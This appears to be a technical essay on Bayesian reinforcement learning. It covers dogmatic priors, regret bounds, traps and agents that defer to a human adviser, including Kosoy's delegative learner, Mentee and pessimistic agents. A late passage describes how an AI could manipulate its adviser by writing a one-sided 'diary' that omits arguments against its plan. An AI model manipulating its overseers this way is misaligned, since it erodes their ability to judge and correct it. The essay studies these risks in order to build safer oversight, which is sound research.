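A bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any policy. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI, whose prior covers all computable environments. They start with such a prior, whose mixture of environments is ξ, and pick any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. They then construct a new prior in three steps:

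1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π.
2. Let ν give a reward of 0 forever after the agent's first departure from π.
3. Mix ν and ξ with weights in the ratio 1 to ε.

The new prior still gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99 per cent sure that departing from π leads to hell, so departing has an expected value below 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. The agent keeps following π as long as π's value under ξ is above 0.01.

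Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π does equally badly, although random guessing would get half the bits right. In a bandit problem, the agent can get stuck on any arm with a positive expected reward. Neither task contains a trap, so believing in one is enough to stop the agent from learning. A designer can choose the prior so that doing nothing is almost the best policy by the agent's own standard.

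The result does not depend on AIXI's uncomputable mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof to classes that do not contain the mixture. The adapted proof pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes any departure forever. The twin gets much more weight than the original.

A dogmatic prior may be unreasonable. AIXI's prior depends on a programming language, and a language in which eternal punishment for leaving π has a very short program looks contrived. But we cannot rule out such a language just by requiring that programs translate between it and some standard language with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the standard language on the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The extra bits in the other direction include a program for π, which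 is short for a policy such as "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which language should be the standard.

Another reply is to restrict the class of environments. If the prior covers only bandits, no dogmatic belief can last over a long enough horizon, because no mistake in a bandit does permanent harm. This follows from Hutter's theorem that the Bayes-optimal policy succeeds in any class where some policy does. The restriction removes the agent's false fears of traps, but it also leaves the agent unable to account for real ones.

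The remaining option is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies Thompson sampling as a method that can ease AIXI's failure to become optimal. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent and eventually performs well on average from the positions it reaches, whatever its prior. They warn that BayesExp must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Extra exploration corrects an agent's false belief that an action leads to permanent disaster by making the agent try it, so the agent will also try actions that really do lead to one.

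## Guarantees weighted by the prior probability of the environment

A bound on average regret also limits the regret in each environment, but the limit is looser for environments with lower prior probability. The fourth response to the two-button proof uses this fact to give every environment its own guarantee.

A separate bound for each environment is useful even to someone who doesn't believe the prior, because it holds in the true environment however that environment came about. A bound on the average over the prior matters only if the prior describes how likely the environments really are. If a designer gives the true environment half the weight it should have, the bound for that environment is twice as large but still holds.

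### From the average to each environment

Suppose a learner's Bayesian regret over T steps is at most B. Regret is never negative, because no learner's expected reward can exceed that of the informed optimal policy. Every term w(μ)·Regret_T(π, μ) in the weighted sum is therefore no larger than the whole sum, which gives

Regret_T(π, μ) ≤ B / w(μ)

With N equally likely environments, each has weight 1/N, so the worst-case regret is at most N times the Bayesian regret. If 20 environments are equally likely and the Bayesian regret over a million steps is 1,000, the regret in each environment is at most 20,000, or 0.02 per step. Kosoy accepts this extra factor of N to turn a Bayesian regret bound for a learner with an adviser into a worst-case bound.

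The inequality can be loose. In Hutter's example with N = 100 possible outputs, a learner that tries them in turn makes between 0 and 99 errors, or 49.5 on average, but the inequality allows up to 4,950 in each environment. In the two-button problem with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, however, the inequality is exact for the unlikely environment. Pressing A gives a Bayesian regret of 500 over 10,000 steps. Dividing that by 0.05 gives a bound of 10,000, which is what the learner loses if B is the good button.

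A limit of 10,000 over 10,000 steps guarantees nothing. The inequality is informative only for environments with a weight above B/T. But by Markov's inequality, the environments where the learner's regret exceeds B/δ have a combined weight of at most δ. A learner with a Bayesian regret of 500 therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance, under its prior, of being in an environment where its regret exceeds 5,000.

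### The price of a complex environment

If the prior halves an environment's weight with each additional bit in its program, the factor 1/w doubles with each bit. Suppose Bayesian regret is √T. An environment that takes k bits to describe then has a regret of at most 2ᵏ·√T. This bound falls below 0.1 per step only when T exceeds 100·4ᵏ. For k = 20, about the length of three typed characters, that is 110 trillion steps, and each further bit multiplies the number of steps by four.

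Leike and Hutter recall that the errors of a universal predictor grow at most in proportion to k, rather than 2ᵏ. A predictor sees the right answer after each mistake, whereas an agent sees only the result of its own action. An agent guessing a 20-bit password may fail 1,048,575 times before it succeeds, even though no failure does lasting harm.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015) state in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* that error bounds for general agents must generally grow at least in proportion to the number of environments. They give a better bound for environments that share parts, which they call *laws*. Each law partially describes an environment, and the bound grows with the number of laws. If a machine has 20 independent components that each work in one of two ways, there are 1,048,576 possible machines but only 40 laws. The bound counts only the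 steps at which the agent falls short of the best it could still do, so it leaves out the lasting loss from a trap.

### Why the Bayes-optimal policy is enough

Hutter proved that if some policy has vanishing regret per step in every environment of a class, so does the Bayes-optimal policy. Hutter also gives a rate. If some policy keeps regret below Δ in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy keeps it below Δ/w(μ) in environment μ, where w(μ) is the prior probability of μ.

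Kosoy calls this the universality property of Bayes-optimality. Her version covers any countable learnable class and any prior that gives each member positive weight, and it lets the policy depend on the horizon. The proof for infinitely many environments takes four steps:

1. Choose a small number ε and a finite group of environments that holds all but ε of the prior weight.
2. Take a learner that succeeds in every environment. For a long enough horizon, its regret per step is below ε throughout the finite group.
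3. The remaining environments add at most ε to its average, because regret per step never exceeds 1. Its Bayesian regret per step is therefore at most 2ε.
4. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well on average, so its regret per step in μ is at most 2ε/w(μ). This goes to zero as ε does, because w(μ) stays fixed.

Suppose the prior covers the button pairs with expected repair times of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the pair with repair time k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), split equally between its two environments, so that the weights sum to 1. A learner that corrects itself after a wrong press loses at most k steps when the repair time is k. Its Bayesian regret over 10,000 steps is at most 4.9, so the Bayes-optimal policy's is too. For a repair time of 10, each environment has weight 1/220, and the bound on regret is about 1,080, or 0.11 per step. For a repair time of 100, the inequality gives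 no guarantee until the horizon reaches about 124,000 steps.

Kosoy also proves that the policy only has to approach Bayes-optimal performance as the horizon grows, which helps because the exact optimum is hard to compute. Another of Kosoy's results is that a countable class is learnable whenever each of its finite subsets is. Every unlearnable countable class therefore contains a finite unlearnable subset, such as a two-button pair.

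No prior can make such a pair learnable. If μ_A has probability 0.999, pressing A has a Bayesian regret of only 10 over 10,000 steps, but the bound on regret in μ_B is 10/0.001, which is again 10,000. Shifting more of the prior to μ_A lowers the Bayesian regret and the probability of μ_B by the same factor, so the bound does not change.

### The regrets a learner can choose between

We can plot each policy for the two-button problem as a point, with its regret in μ_A on the horizontal axis and its regret in μ_B on the vertical axis. A learner that presses A with probability p is at ((1−p)T, pT). As p falls from 1 to 0, the point moves along a straight line from (0, T) to (T, 0). For the class to be learnable, there would have to be policies whose points, divided by T, approach the origin, but here the divided points all lie on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

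A prior affects which points on the line have the lowest average regret, but it doesn't change the line itself. If μ_A is more likely than μ_B, the lowest average is at (0, T), where the learner always presses A. If μ_B is more likely, the lowest average is at the other end. With equal probabilities, every point has the same average regret of T/2, so even this prior gives no reason to prefer the fair coin toss that minimises the worst-case regret.

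A safe action changes the set of attainable points. If waiting pays 0.9 per step, the lower edge of the set bends inwards to the point for waiting, and the prior decides which corner is best. For T = 10,000, the corners are:

| Policy | Regret in μ_A | Regret in μ_B | Lowest average when the probability of μ_A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 10,000 | above 0.9 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | between 0.1 and 0.9 |
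| Press B | 10,000 | 0 | below 0.1 |

Suppose a policy does worse than the Bayes-optimal one in only one environment, ν, where it loses x. Hutter proves that its gain in any other environment, ρ, is at most x times the prior probability of ν divided by that of ρ. If μ_A has prior probability 0.95 and μ_B has 0.05, this ratio is 19. Waiting instead of pressing A loses 1,000 in μ_A and gains 9,000 in μ_B. The gain is only 9 for each unit lost, so pressing A remains best.

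### Why Pareto optimality rules out nothing

A designer who distrusts all priors might settle for *Pareto optimality*, which does not weight environments. A policy is Pareto optimal for a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal if every environment has positive prior weight, since any policy that beat it by this standard would also have a higher weighted average.

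In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality does exclude bad policies. If we add the harmless test from earlier to the two-button problem, a learner can find out which button is good and then press it, earning T−1 in both environments. A learner that finds out and then presses the other button earns nothing in either, so it is not Pareto optimal.

Leike and Hutter prove, however, that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose policy σ did at least as well as policy π in every environment and better in some. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" of π, which first reproduces h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take next and 0 forever if it does not. σ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.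 The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

The perverse learner also has a buddy environment, in which the test result means the opposite of what it seems to mean. The construction is the two-button problem with the irreversible press moved to the point where the two policies first differ. It needs only finitely many states, so the standard is just as empty for the much smaller class of finite, partially observable MDPs.

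Adding weights makes the standard meaningful again, but the ranking of policies then depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter show this for Legg-Hutter intelligence, which averages a policy's value over all computable environments under a universal prior. For any version of AIXI, a new prior can give weight 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. Under this prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, as does any deterministic policy with the same first action, and every other deterministic policy scores at least 0.999.

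### Priors that expect to succeed

If weights are unavoidable, a designer might choose them to favour environments where learning works. In the 2018 discussion, Kosoy put the two-button problem to Taylor and asked what assumption could exclude one of the environments. Treating the buttons alike would mean excluding both environments. Taylor preferred to keep both and give up the learning guarantee.

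Kosoy wanted a definition of intelligence under which it is no coincidence that an intelligent agent does well in its world. She sketched an "optimistic" prior, which starts from an ordinary universal prior ζ₀ and shifts weight towards environments where the agent would have little regret. The agent's policy depends on the prior, so the two have to fit each other. An equation in this spirit is

ζ(μ) ∝ ζ₀(μ) · exp(−β · regret per step in μ of the agent that believes ζ)

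Here β sets the strength of the optimism. The agent is nearly Bayes-optimal for ζ, but sometimes takes actions that seem slightly worse, so the prior also favours worlds that tolerate small errors. Kosoy compares a solution to an equilibrium in a cooperative game, where one player picks the environment, the other picks the policy, and both want low regret.

The two-button problem illustrates such equilibria. Let ζ₀ give each environment probability 1/2, set β to 4, and let the agent press A with odds of exp(4·(q_A − q_B)), where q_A and q_B are the probabilities it assigns to the two environments. The equation then has three solutions, with q_A equal to 0.5, about 0.98 and about 0.02. Kosoy suggests that one might keep only the Pareto-efficient equilibria, which excludes the even split. The agent then assigns about 98 per cent probability to one environment without having observed anything,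 and the equation does not determine which one.

Taylor called the proposal a hack because the agent would assume that the environment is good to it in some general, magical way. In Taylor's view, the agent should expect only the particular kinds of good fortune that follow from knowledge of how the world works. Taylor compared the general assumption to assuming that things end up lower than one would otherwise expect, instead of having a theory of gravity. The objection is decisive for the two buttons, because the equation makes the agent confident without making the button it favours any more likely to be the good one.

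An agent can also be optimistic in how it chooses actions, instead of in its prior. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment where it could earn the most reward, follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts it, and then deletes every environment that the observations rule out. Because the list is finite, the agent eventually stops having to switch. The last environment it picks may not be the true one, but it correctly predicts everything the agent experiences. The best reward achievable in it is also at least as high as in the true environment, so from then on the agent acts optimally given its current position.

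This comes with an explicit bound on the number of errors, meaning steps on which the agent falls short of the best attainable value by more than 1 per cent of the maximum. With ten environments and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent makes at most about 4,600 errors. In the two-button problem, the best achievable reward is the same under each hypothesis, so the agent acts on the first one on its list. If that hypothesis is wrong, the agent never receives any reward again, but this counts as only one error.

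Sunehag and Hutter (2015) defend optimism as more sensible than exploring for its own sake. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that seeks out whatever is most uncertain tries the first, although its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An optimist never does this, but it would prefer an option between 0.2 and 0.85 to the one between 0.7 and 0.8, even though the first averages 0.525 under uniform beliefs and the second 0.75. Sunehag and Hutter consider this reasonable when the choice is one of many and the agent cannot plan over its whole life, since the agent continues to benefit from a good discovery.

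That defence requires the agent to survive a bad discovery. An optimistic agent like UCRL2 would give up a safe reward of 0.9 per step for a button that might give 1, no matter how likely it thought the button was to end all reward. Sunehag and Hutter describe a more careful agent that first discards every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment it considers possible, and is optimistic about the rest. If the safe option is available, this agent takes it and gets 0.1 less per step than a good button would give. If not, it discards both buttons and has to reconsider them.

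### One environment or two

All these guarantees depend on how the designer divides uncertainty into environments. Suppose a fair coin decides which button is good. If the coin is flipped inside a single environment, the learner has no regret, and so there is no trap. If the coin instead selects one of two environments, regret is linear, although the learner's chance of ruin is the same.

The problem also arises without irreversible actions. Suppose a learner guesses 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and earns 1 for each correct guess. We can describe this as a single random environment or as a separate deterministic environment for every possible sequence of tosses. The table gives expected rewards, which for the second description are averaged over the environments.

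| Task over 10,000 steps | Description | Informed policy earns | Learner earns | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One press of two buttons | One environment | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| One press of two buttons | Two environments | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Guessing coin tosses | One environment | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Guessing coin tosses | One environment per sequence | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

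Hutter proves in general that dividing a mixture of environments more finely can increase Bayesian regret but never reduce it. The learner's reward stays the same, because a fixed policy's reward in a mixture is the weighted average of its rewards in the members. The informed optimal policy can adapt to each member, so its reward can rise but not fall. At one extreme, a designer can merge the entire prior into one environment, where the Bayes-optimal policy has no regret. At the other extreme, Hutter remarks, a reader who doubts objective probabilities may assume that the true environment is deterministic. If the class then contains every sequence of coin tosses, guessing the tosses has linear regret.

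Kosoy concluded that whether something is a trap depends on which uncertainty we attribute to the agent's ignorance and which to chance in the world. This makes it hard to state an assumption such as "the world contains only dangers that we can foresee". The assumption becomes a condition on the whole prior rather than on individual environments, and Kosoy was not sure that it amounts to more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

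It is fair to criticise a learner for its regret only if it could have found out which environment it was in. In a bandit, the learner can eventually find this out from its own observations while losing little reward, so it is at fault if its regret persists. Past tosses of a fair coin reveal nothing about the next one, so the same criticism would be absurd. In the two-button problem, the regret of 5,000 measures what it would be worth to ask which button is good, if somebody knows. If nobody can know, no design could have avoided the loss.

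## Asking an adviser when the possible environments are known

Somebody often knows which button is good. A pilot knows which manoeuvres would destroy an aircraft, and an experienced mushroom hunter recognises the deadly species. Both learned this from other people, since neither could have found it out by trial and error. The fifth response to the two-button proof lets a machine also draw on people's knowledge, by asking an adviser.

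Kosoy sees two ways to give a learner such knowledge. A designer can write it down as a formal specification, or a person can be available to advise the learner while it works. She prefers the second because human knowledge is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. A mushroom hunter may be unable to list every feature that separates an edible cap from a poisonous one, yet still tell them apart every time. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck until the child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

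In the two-button problem, an adviser serves the same purpose as the harmless test described earlier. It is harder to say how good the adviser must be and how often the learner must ask. Kosoy answered both questions in a 2019 paper with what was, to her knowledge, the first regret bound for this setting. The bound applies when the learner starts with a list of possible environments and knows how the adviser would behave in each.

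### What makes an adviser sane

Kosoy adds one action, ⊥, to a finite MDP. The learner takes ⊥ to delegate the current step to the adviser, who then acts in its place. The learner sees both the adviser's action and the state that follows.

An adviser is *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

1. It never takes an action that leads into a trap, in the limiting sense defined earlier.
2. With probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons.

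The second condition is easy to meet. With ε = 0.01, the adviser may waste 98 steps in a hundred. The first condition is stricter because it allows no exceptions. If an adviser presses the wrong button one time in ten, a learner that relies on its press has a regret of T/10, which is linear. Kosoy has said that the result extends to advisers that sometimes take unsafe actions, provided they do so with a probability far smaller than ε.

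The learner begins with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the adviser, giving the probability of every next state and the probability that the adviser takes each action in each state. The adviser is ε-sane under every hypothesis. The learner knows the reward of every state in advance.

### The algorithm and the two buttons

Kosoy's algorithm is posterior sampling with a safety check. It divides time into intervals of L steps and works as follows:

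1. At the start of an interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs.
2. At each step, find the action that is optimal under the drawn hypothesis and that the adviser would take with probability above ε.
3. Take this action only if, under every hypothesis still in play, the adviser would sometimes take it in this state. Otherwise delegate.
4. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the adviser's action.
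5. Drop every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

(If the learner drops the drawn hypothesis in the middle of an interval, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when none does.)

The third step works because a sane adviser never enters a trap, so any action the adviser sometimes takes under a given hypothesis must be safe under that hypothesis. An action that passes the check for every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe in the true environment, as long as the learner has not dropped the true hypothesis. The learner may even take an action it has never seen the adviser take, if the adviser would sometimes take it under every remaining hypothesis. This makes the rule slightly looser than Cohen and colleagues' description, in which the learner repeats only what it has seen the adviser do in the same state.

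In the two-button problem, a sane adviser always presses A in μ_A and always presses B in μ_B. If the learner draws μ_A, its proposed action is A. The adviser never presses A in μ_B, so this action fails the check and the learner delegates. If the adviser then presses A, the learner's probability for μ_B drops to zero. Because the adviser pressed the good button, the learner has no regret at any horizon. A learner that draws μ_B delegates for the same reason and also learns from the adviser's choice which environment it is in. One delegation is therefore enough to avoid regret in this problem, whereas no learner acting alone can keep its worst-case regret below T/2.

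The learner loses more when the adviser is less decisive. Suppose the learner also has the earlier safe action, worth 1/2 per step, and the adviser presses the right button with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits. The learner delegates at every step until it sees a press. On average, the adviser waits nine times before pressing, for a total loss of 4.5, which does not grow with the horizon.

### How much regret remains

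For the general case, Kosoy bounds regret on the scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the N hypotheses. With A actions, the bound is

C · [ ηN + t/L + √((1−γ)·L·ln N/η) + (1−γ)·L·(ln N/η²)·(1/ε + A) ]

Here C is an unspecified constant, and t is the number of steps of reward lost to a repairable mistake. Each term covers a different way to lose reward. The learner may drop the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N−1). It may lose reward each time it changes plan, which happens less often when intervals are longer. It may follow the optimal policy for a wrong hypothesis until the observations correct it. The last term covers delegation, and it is large because the proof counts an interval as lost if the learner asks even once during it.

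The designer chooses η and L. A lower threshold makes it less likely that the learner drops the truth, but more likely that an improbable hypothesis forces it to ask. All four terms shrink at the same rate if η falls like (1−γ)^(1/4) and L grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4). After multiplying by N to cover every hypothesis separately, Kosoy obtains

regret per step ≤ C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t+1) · (1−γ) ]^(1/4)

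Without the scaling, total regret is of order (1−γ)^(−3/4), or T^(3/4) for a horizon of T. The number of delegations is only of order (1−γ)^(−1/4).

The learner delegates rarely because each delegation is informative. Suppose the learner wants to take an action but has to delegate to the adviser. Under the drawn hypothesis, which has probability at least η, the adviser takes that action more than a fraction ε of the time. Under some other remaining hypothesis, also with probability at least η, the adviser never takes it. Seeing what the adviser does therefore gives the learner, on average, information of order ηε about which hypothesis is true. The learner initially lacks only ln N of this information, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times.

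The table applies these formulas to ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, with C set to 1.

| Horizon 1/(1−γ) | Interval length | Drop hypotheses below | Expected delegations, at most | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 75 | 1.3% | 4,500 | 1.3 (empty) |
| 10¹² | 750 | 0.13% | 45,000 | 0.13 |
| 10¹⁶ | 7,500 | 0.013% | 450,000 | 0.013 |

The limits on delegations are averages over the ten hypotheses. They hold unless the learner drops the true hypothesis, and the probability of that is at most 1.2 per cent in the middle row. At a horizon of a trillion steps, the learner asks at most about once in 22 million steps. The regret bound is much weaker and guarantees nothing at a hundred million steps. The true constant may also be larger than 1.

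The number of hypotheses affects the bound most. Going from ten hypotheses to twenty triples the bound, so the learner needs a horizon about 83 times as long for the same guarantee. The machine with 20 two-way components from the previous section gives 1,048,576 hypotheses, and with the other numbers unchanged, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about 10³⁹ steps. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of states and actions are also possible, which would avoid this dependence, but leaves them to later work.

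The designer must also give the algorithm its horizon in advance, since η and L depend on it, and a value for ε. A designer who doesn't know ε can assume a value that shrinks slowly as the horizon grows. Regret per step still goes to zero, but the designer no longer has a numerical bound for any particular horizon.

### Why copying the adviser is not enough

If the adviser never enters a trap, the learner can stay safe by delegating every step, but it may earn far less than the best policy would. In a bandit, every action is safe, so even an adviser that picks arms at random is ε-sane if ε is smaller than one divided by the number of arms. If there are four arms, one of which pays 1 and the others nothing, a learner that always delegates to this adviser earns 0.25 per step on average, so its regret stays at 0.75 per step.

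Kosoy's learner does much better with the same adviser. Every arm passes the safety check, so the learner never has to ask, and it finds the best arm by ordinary posterior sampling. Such a weak adviser is enough because the learner uses it to find out which actions are safe and learns from its own experience which of those are good. The definition of sanity needs its second condition because the learner could never establish that the best action was safe if the adviser never took it.

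### The earlier versions and the objections to them

Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), covers environments that may depend on the whole history. The learner doesn't see its rewards, so it has to learn from the adviser what is worth doing as well as what is safe. This requires a better adviser. The adviser may be a *soft maximiser*, which chooses an action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, but its rationality parameter β must grow faster than T^(2/3).

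A commenter named Tom asked how this could be safe, since a soft maximiser takes every action with positive probability, including those that lead into traps. Kosoy answered with an example of three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap that destroys all the value, action 1 wastes one step out of T by earning nothing, and action 2 earns 1. With a horizon T of a million steps and β = 10,000, the adviser is about e^(10,000) times less likely to take action 0 than action 2, but only about 1 per cent less likely to take action 1. It therefore almost never enters the trap, but wastes almost half its steps on action 1.

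The same example shows why the learner shouldn't always ask the adviser, who earns only about 1/2 per step. The learner delegates on about T^(2/3) steps and then always takes the action the adviser took most often, so its reward per step approaches 1 as T grows.

Tom then argued that if the learner has any positive probability of entering a trap, its regret must be linear. This would be right for a single policy that runs forever with a fixed probability of disaster. But Kosoy's learner and adviser each use a different policy for each horizon, so the probability can fall as the horizon grows. If it falls like T^(−1/3), the expected loss is 10,000 over a million steps, or 0.01 per step, and a million over a billion steps, or 0.001 per step. This satisfies the definition of learnability used here, but it is a demanding requirement for the adviser, who has to become more careful as the horizon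 grows.

Another commenter, Alex, explained where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Suppose the learner acts alone whenever some action has an expected loss below 1/(β·T^(1/x)), where x is yet to be chosen. Over T steps, the learner loses about T^(1−1/x)/β by acting alone. It also delegates about T^(2/x) times and loses about 1/β each time, for a total of about T^(2/x)/β. The two losses balance at x = 3, where both equal T^(2/3)/β. The combined loss goes to zero only if β grows faster than T^(2/3).

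Later in 2017, Kosoy replaced this demanding adviser with the merely sane one. The new theorem assumes that the learner sees its own rewards and that the environment is a finite MDP, and regret grows like T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3). The theorem still allows traps. One reader suspected otherwise because the proof assumes that every state can be reached from the starting state, but that is a much weaker condition than being able to get from any state to any other. The two-button problem meets the proof's condition because the learner can reach both outcomes from the start, even though it can never get from one to the other.

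A more serious limitation is that the adviser has to know the environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers an adviser who only has beliefs about it. A learner that trusts those beliefs to be well calibrated eventually does as well as the Bayes-optimal policy under them. An adviser who is 95 per cent sure that A is the good button will press A, so the learner has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. Kosoy considers this about the best one can expect, and the two-button proof supports her view.

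### Mentee, which asks when it expects to learn

Cohen and colleagues do not require the environment to be a finite MDP. Their agent, Mentee, considers every environment with computable probabilities. The adviser, whom they call a mentor, need not be close to optimal. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose, so it never explores by itself.

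Mentee starts with a prior over environments and a separate prior over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step it calculates how much it would expect to learn about both by letting the mentor act for the next m steps. It does this for every length m and defers with probability

Σ over m and k of 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (η/m) · expected information from m steps, as estimated k steps ago}

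Here k runs from 0 to m−1, or stops at the first step if that comes sooner, and η is now a constant that sets how readily Mentee explores. Later in the run, the weights add up to 1, with half the total on single steps and a sixth on pairs. Mentee includes the earlier estimates so that a stretch of m instructive steps, once started, has a reasonable chance of finishing.

Cohen and colleagues assume that both priors have finite entropy and include the truth, and that Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded. They prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the value of following the mentor. The first result holds because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, and it would gain infinite information if it kept deferring with a probability above some fixed level. Once little remains to be learned, Mentee can accurately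 estimate both what the mentor would earn and what it earns itself. If the mentor would do clearly better, Mentee would notice and change its behaviour.

They tested Mentee in the grid of traps described earlier, with a mentor that avoids the traps and otherwise moves at random. Mentee deferred on 6.7 per cent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points, and earned more on average than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee wasn't given the mentor's policy in advance. Its hypotheses allowed 15 sets of directions from which the mentor might choose at random in each of the 100 cells, so the number of possible policies had 118 digits. But the true policy was among them and the mentor never made a fatal mistake, so the experiment shows how Mentee can perform when its assumptions hold.

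The theorem compares Mentee with the mentor from the position Mentee has reached, so, like asymptotic optimality, it does not count earlier disasters against Mentee. Suppose Mentee gives A a probability of 0.95 of being the good button and has no idea which button the mentor would press. With the value of η used in the experiment, it defers on the first step with a probability of about 7 per cent. Otherwise it presses A, and if B was the good button, it loses everything. The theorem still holds, because the mentor could do no better from there.

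Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, because Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself while trying to earn reward. Kosoy's learner delegates in this example because it checks its action against every hypothesis it has not dropped, including the unlikely one. That check requires a finite list of hypotheses about simple environments. Mentee does not need such a list, but it has no comparable protection.

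### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter addressed this weakness in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent selects models of the world from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward across these models is highest. Because such an agent is reluctant to explore, it can defer to a mentor.

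In the two-button problem with a safe action worth 0.9 per step, suppose an agent assigns μ_A a probability of 0.95. If it keeps the most probable models until their total probability reaches 0.9, it considers only μ_A and presses A. With a threshold of 0.99, it also considers μ_B. Either button might then lead to zero reward, so the agent waits unless the mentor acts.

Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. If the share is high enough, and under an assumption about which models the agent considers, it is also unlikely ever to cause an event of a given kind that has not happened before. The designers don't have to specify the event in advance.

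This is the argument about the tenth mushroom with permanent ruin in place of permanent bliss. The pessimistic agent considers an environment that matches the true one until the unprecedented event and gives no reward afterwards. No observation before the event can rule out this environment, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account and avoids the event.

This protection applies to harmless novelties as well as harmful ones. If the mentor never eats a certain edible mushroom, the agent has the same reason to avoid it as it has to avoid a deadly one. If the mentor has caused a disaster once, the guarantee doesn't cover a repeat of it, because it is no longer unprecedented. The designer doesn't have to list every danger, but gives up gains that the mentor never tried for.

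### When the adviser does not understand the situation

All these agents depend on an adviser who acts sensibly when asked. Kosoy's definition requires sanity in every state, including states the adviser would never have reached alone. The learner can still reach those states because her safety check applies to one action at a time. If an adviser would take each of 20 successive actions with probability 0.1, the adviser would complete all 20 with probability 10⁻²⁰. The learner may take all 20 and then ask for help in a state no adviser has seen.

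In the 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a commenter pointed out that if an AI is in the middle of building a nuclear reactor and the adviser doesn't understand reactors, there is little reason to expect the adviser's next action to be safe.

Kosoy agreed that the problem is real and traced part of it to memory. A person working alone remembers the reasoning behind earlier steps and uses it to choose the next one, but a person who takes over from a machine lacks that reasoning, even if the machine did exactly what the person would have done. Her remedy is a *diary*, in which the adviser writes down as much of this reasoning as possible. The diary counts as part of the environment, so the adviser's actions can depend on its contents. If the adviser would never start work on a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, the learner gets no evidence that starting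 without that explanation is safe. The learner therefore has to keep the diary too.

The commenter replied that this amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy accepted the comparison but thought it notable that designers would not need a separate technique for transparency, since it would follow from learning which actions the adviser considers acceptable. This helps only if real advisers are that disciplined. An engineer who sometimes approves plans without reading them would teach the learner that unexplained plans are safe.

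The diary can also mislead. Kosoy suggested building in the assumption that writing in it has no side effects, but an entry that persuades a person changes what that person does next. She has since acknowledged that an AI could write down every argument the adviser might have thought of for a plan and leave out every argument against it. She considers the diary alone insufficient protection against manipulation and hopes to strengthen it with a method based on debate.

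Cohen and colleagues give a different reason for asking a mentor to act rather than to judge a plan. A mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger, so acting can require less understanding than judging. If the mentor can recognise risky actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the mentor block them, since this interferes less with the agent. Their defence of asking the mentor to act is reasonable as long as ordinary actions are safe. It fails once the reactor is running and needs an unfamiliar action to prevent a meltdown.

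Kosoy has also worked on that case. *New paper* (2019), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported her research, describes a variant in which the agent can limit catastrophes that the adviser could not have handled alone. The standard version excludes such cases by assuming that the adviser can always avoid a trap. MIRI also reports that, under certain assumptions, the learner never lets anyone tamper with its reward signal or the advice it receives. The 2017 version had this protection only if the adviser treated tampering as if the worst possible policy would take over afterwards, a condition Kosoy called much too strong.

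None of these changes removes the need for good human judgement. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that a later delegative scheme still relies on people to give well-calibrated estimates of how likely a plan is to succeed.

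## Asking an adviser when a situation is unfamiliar

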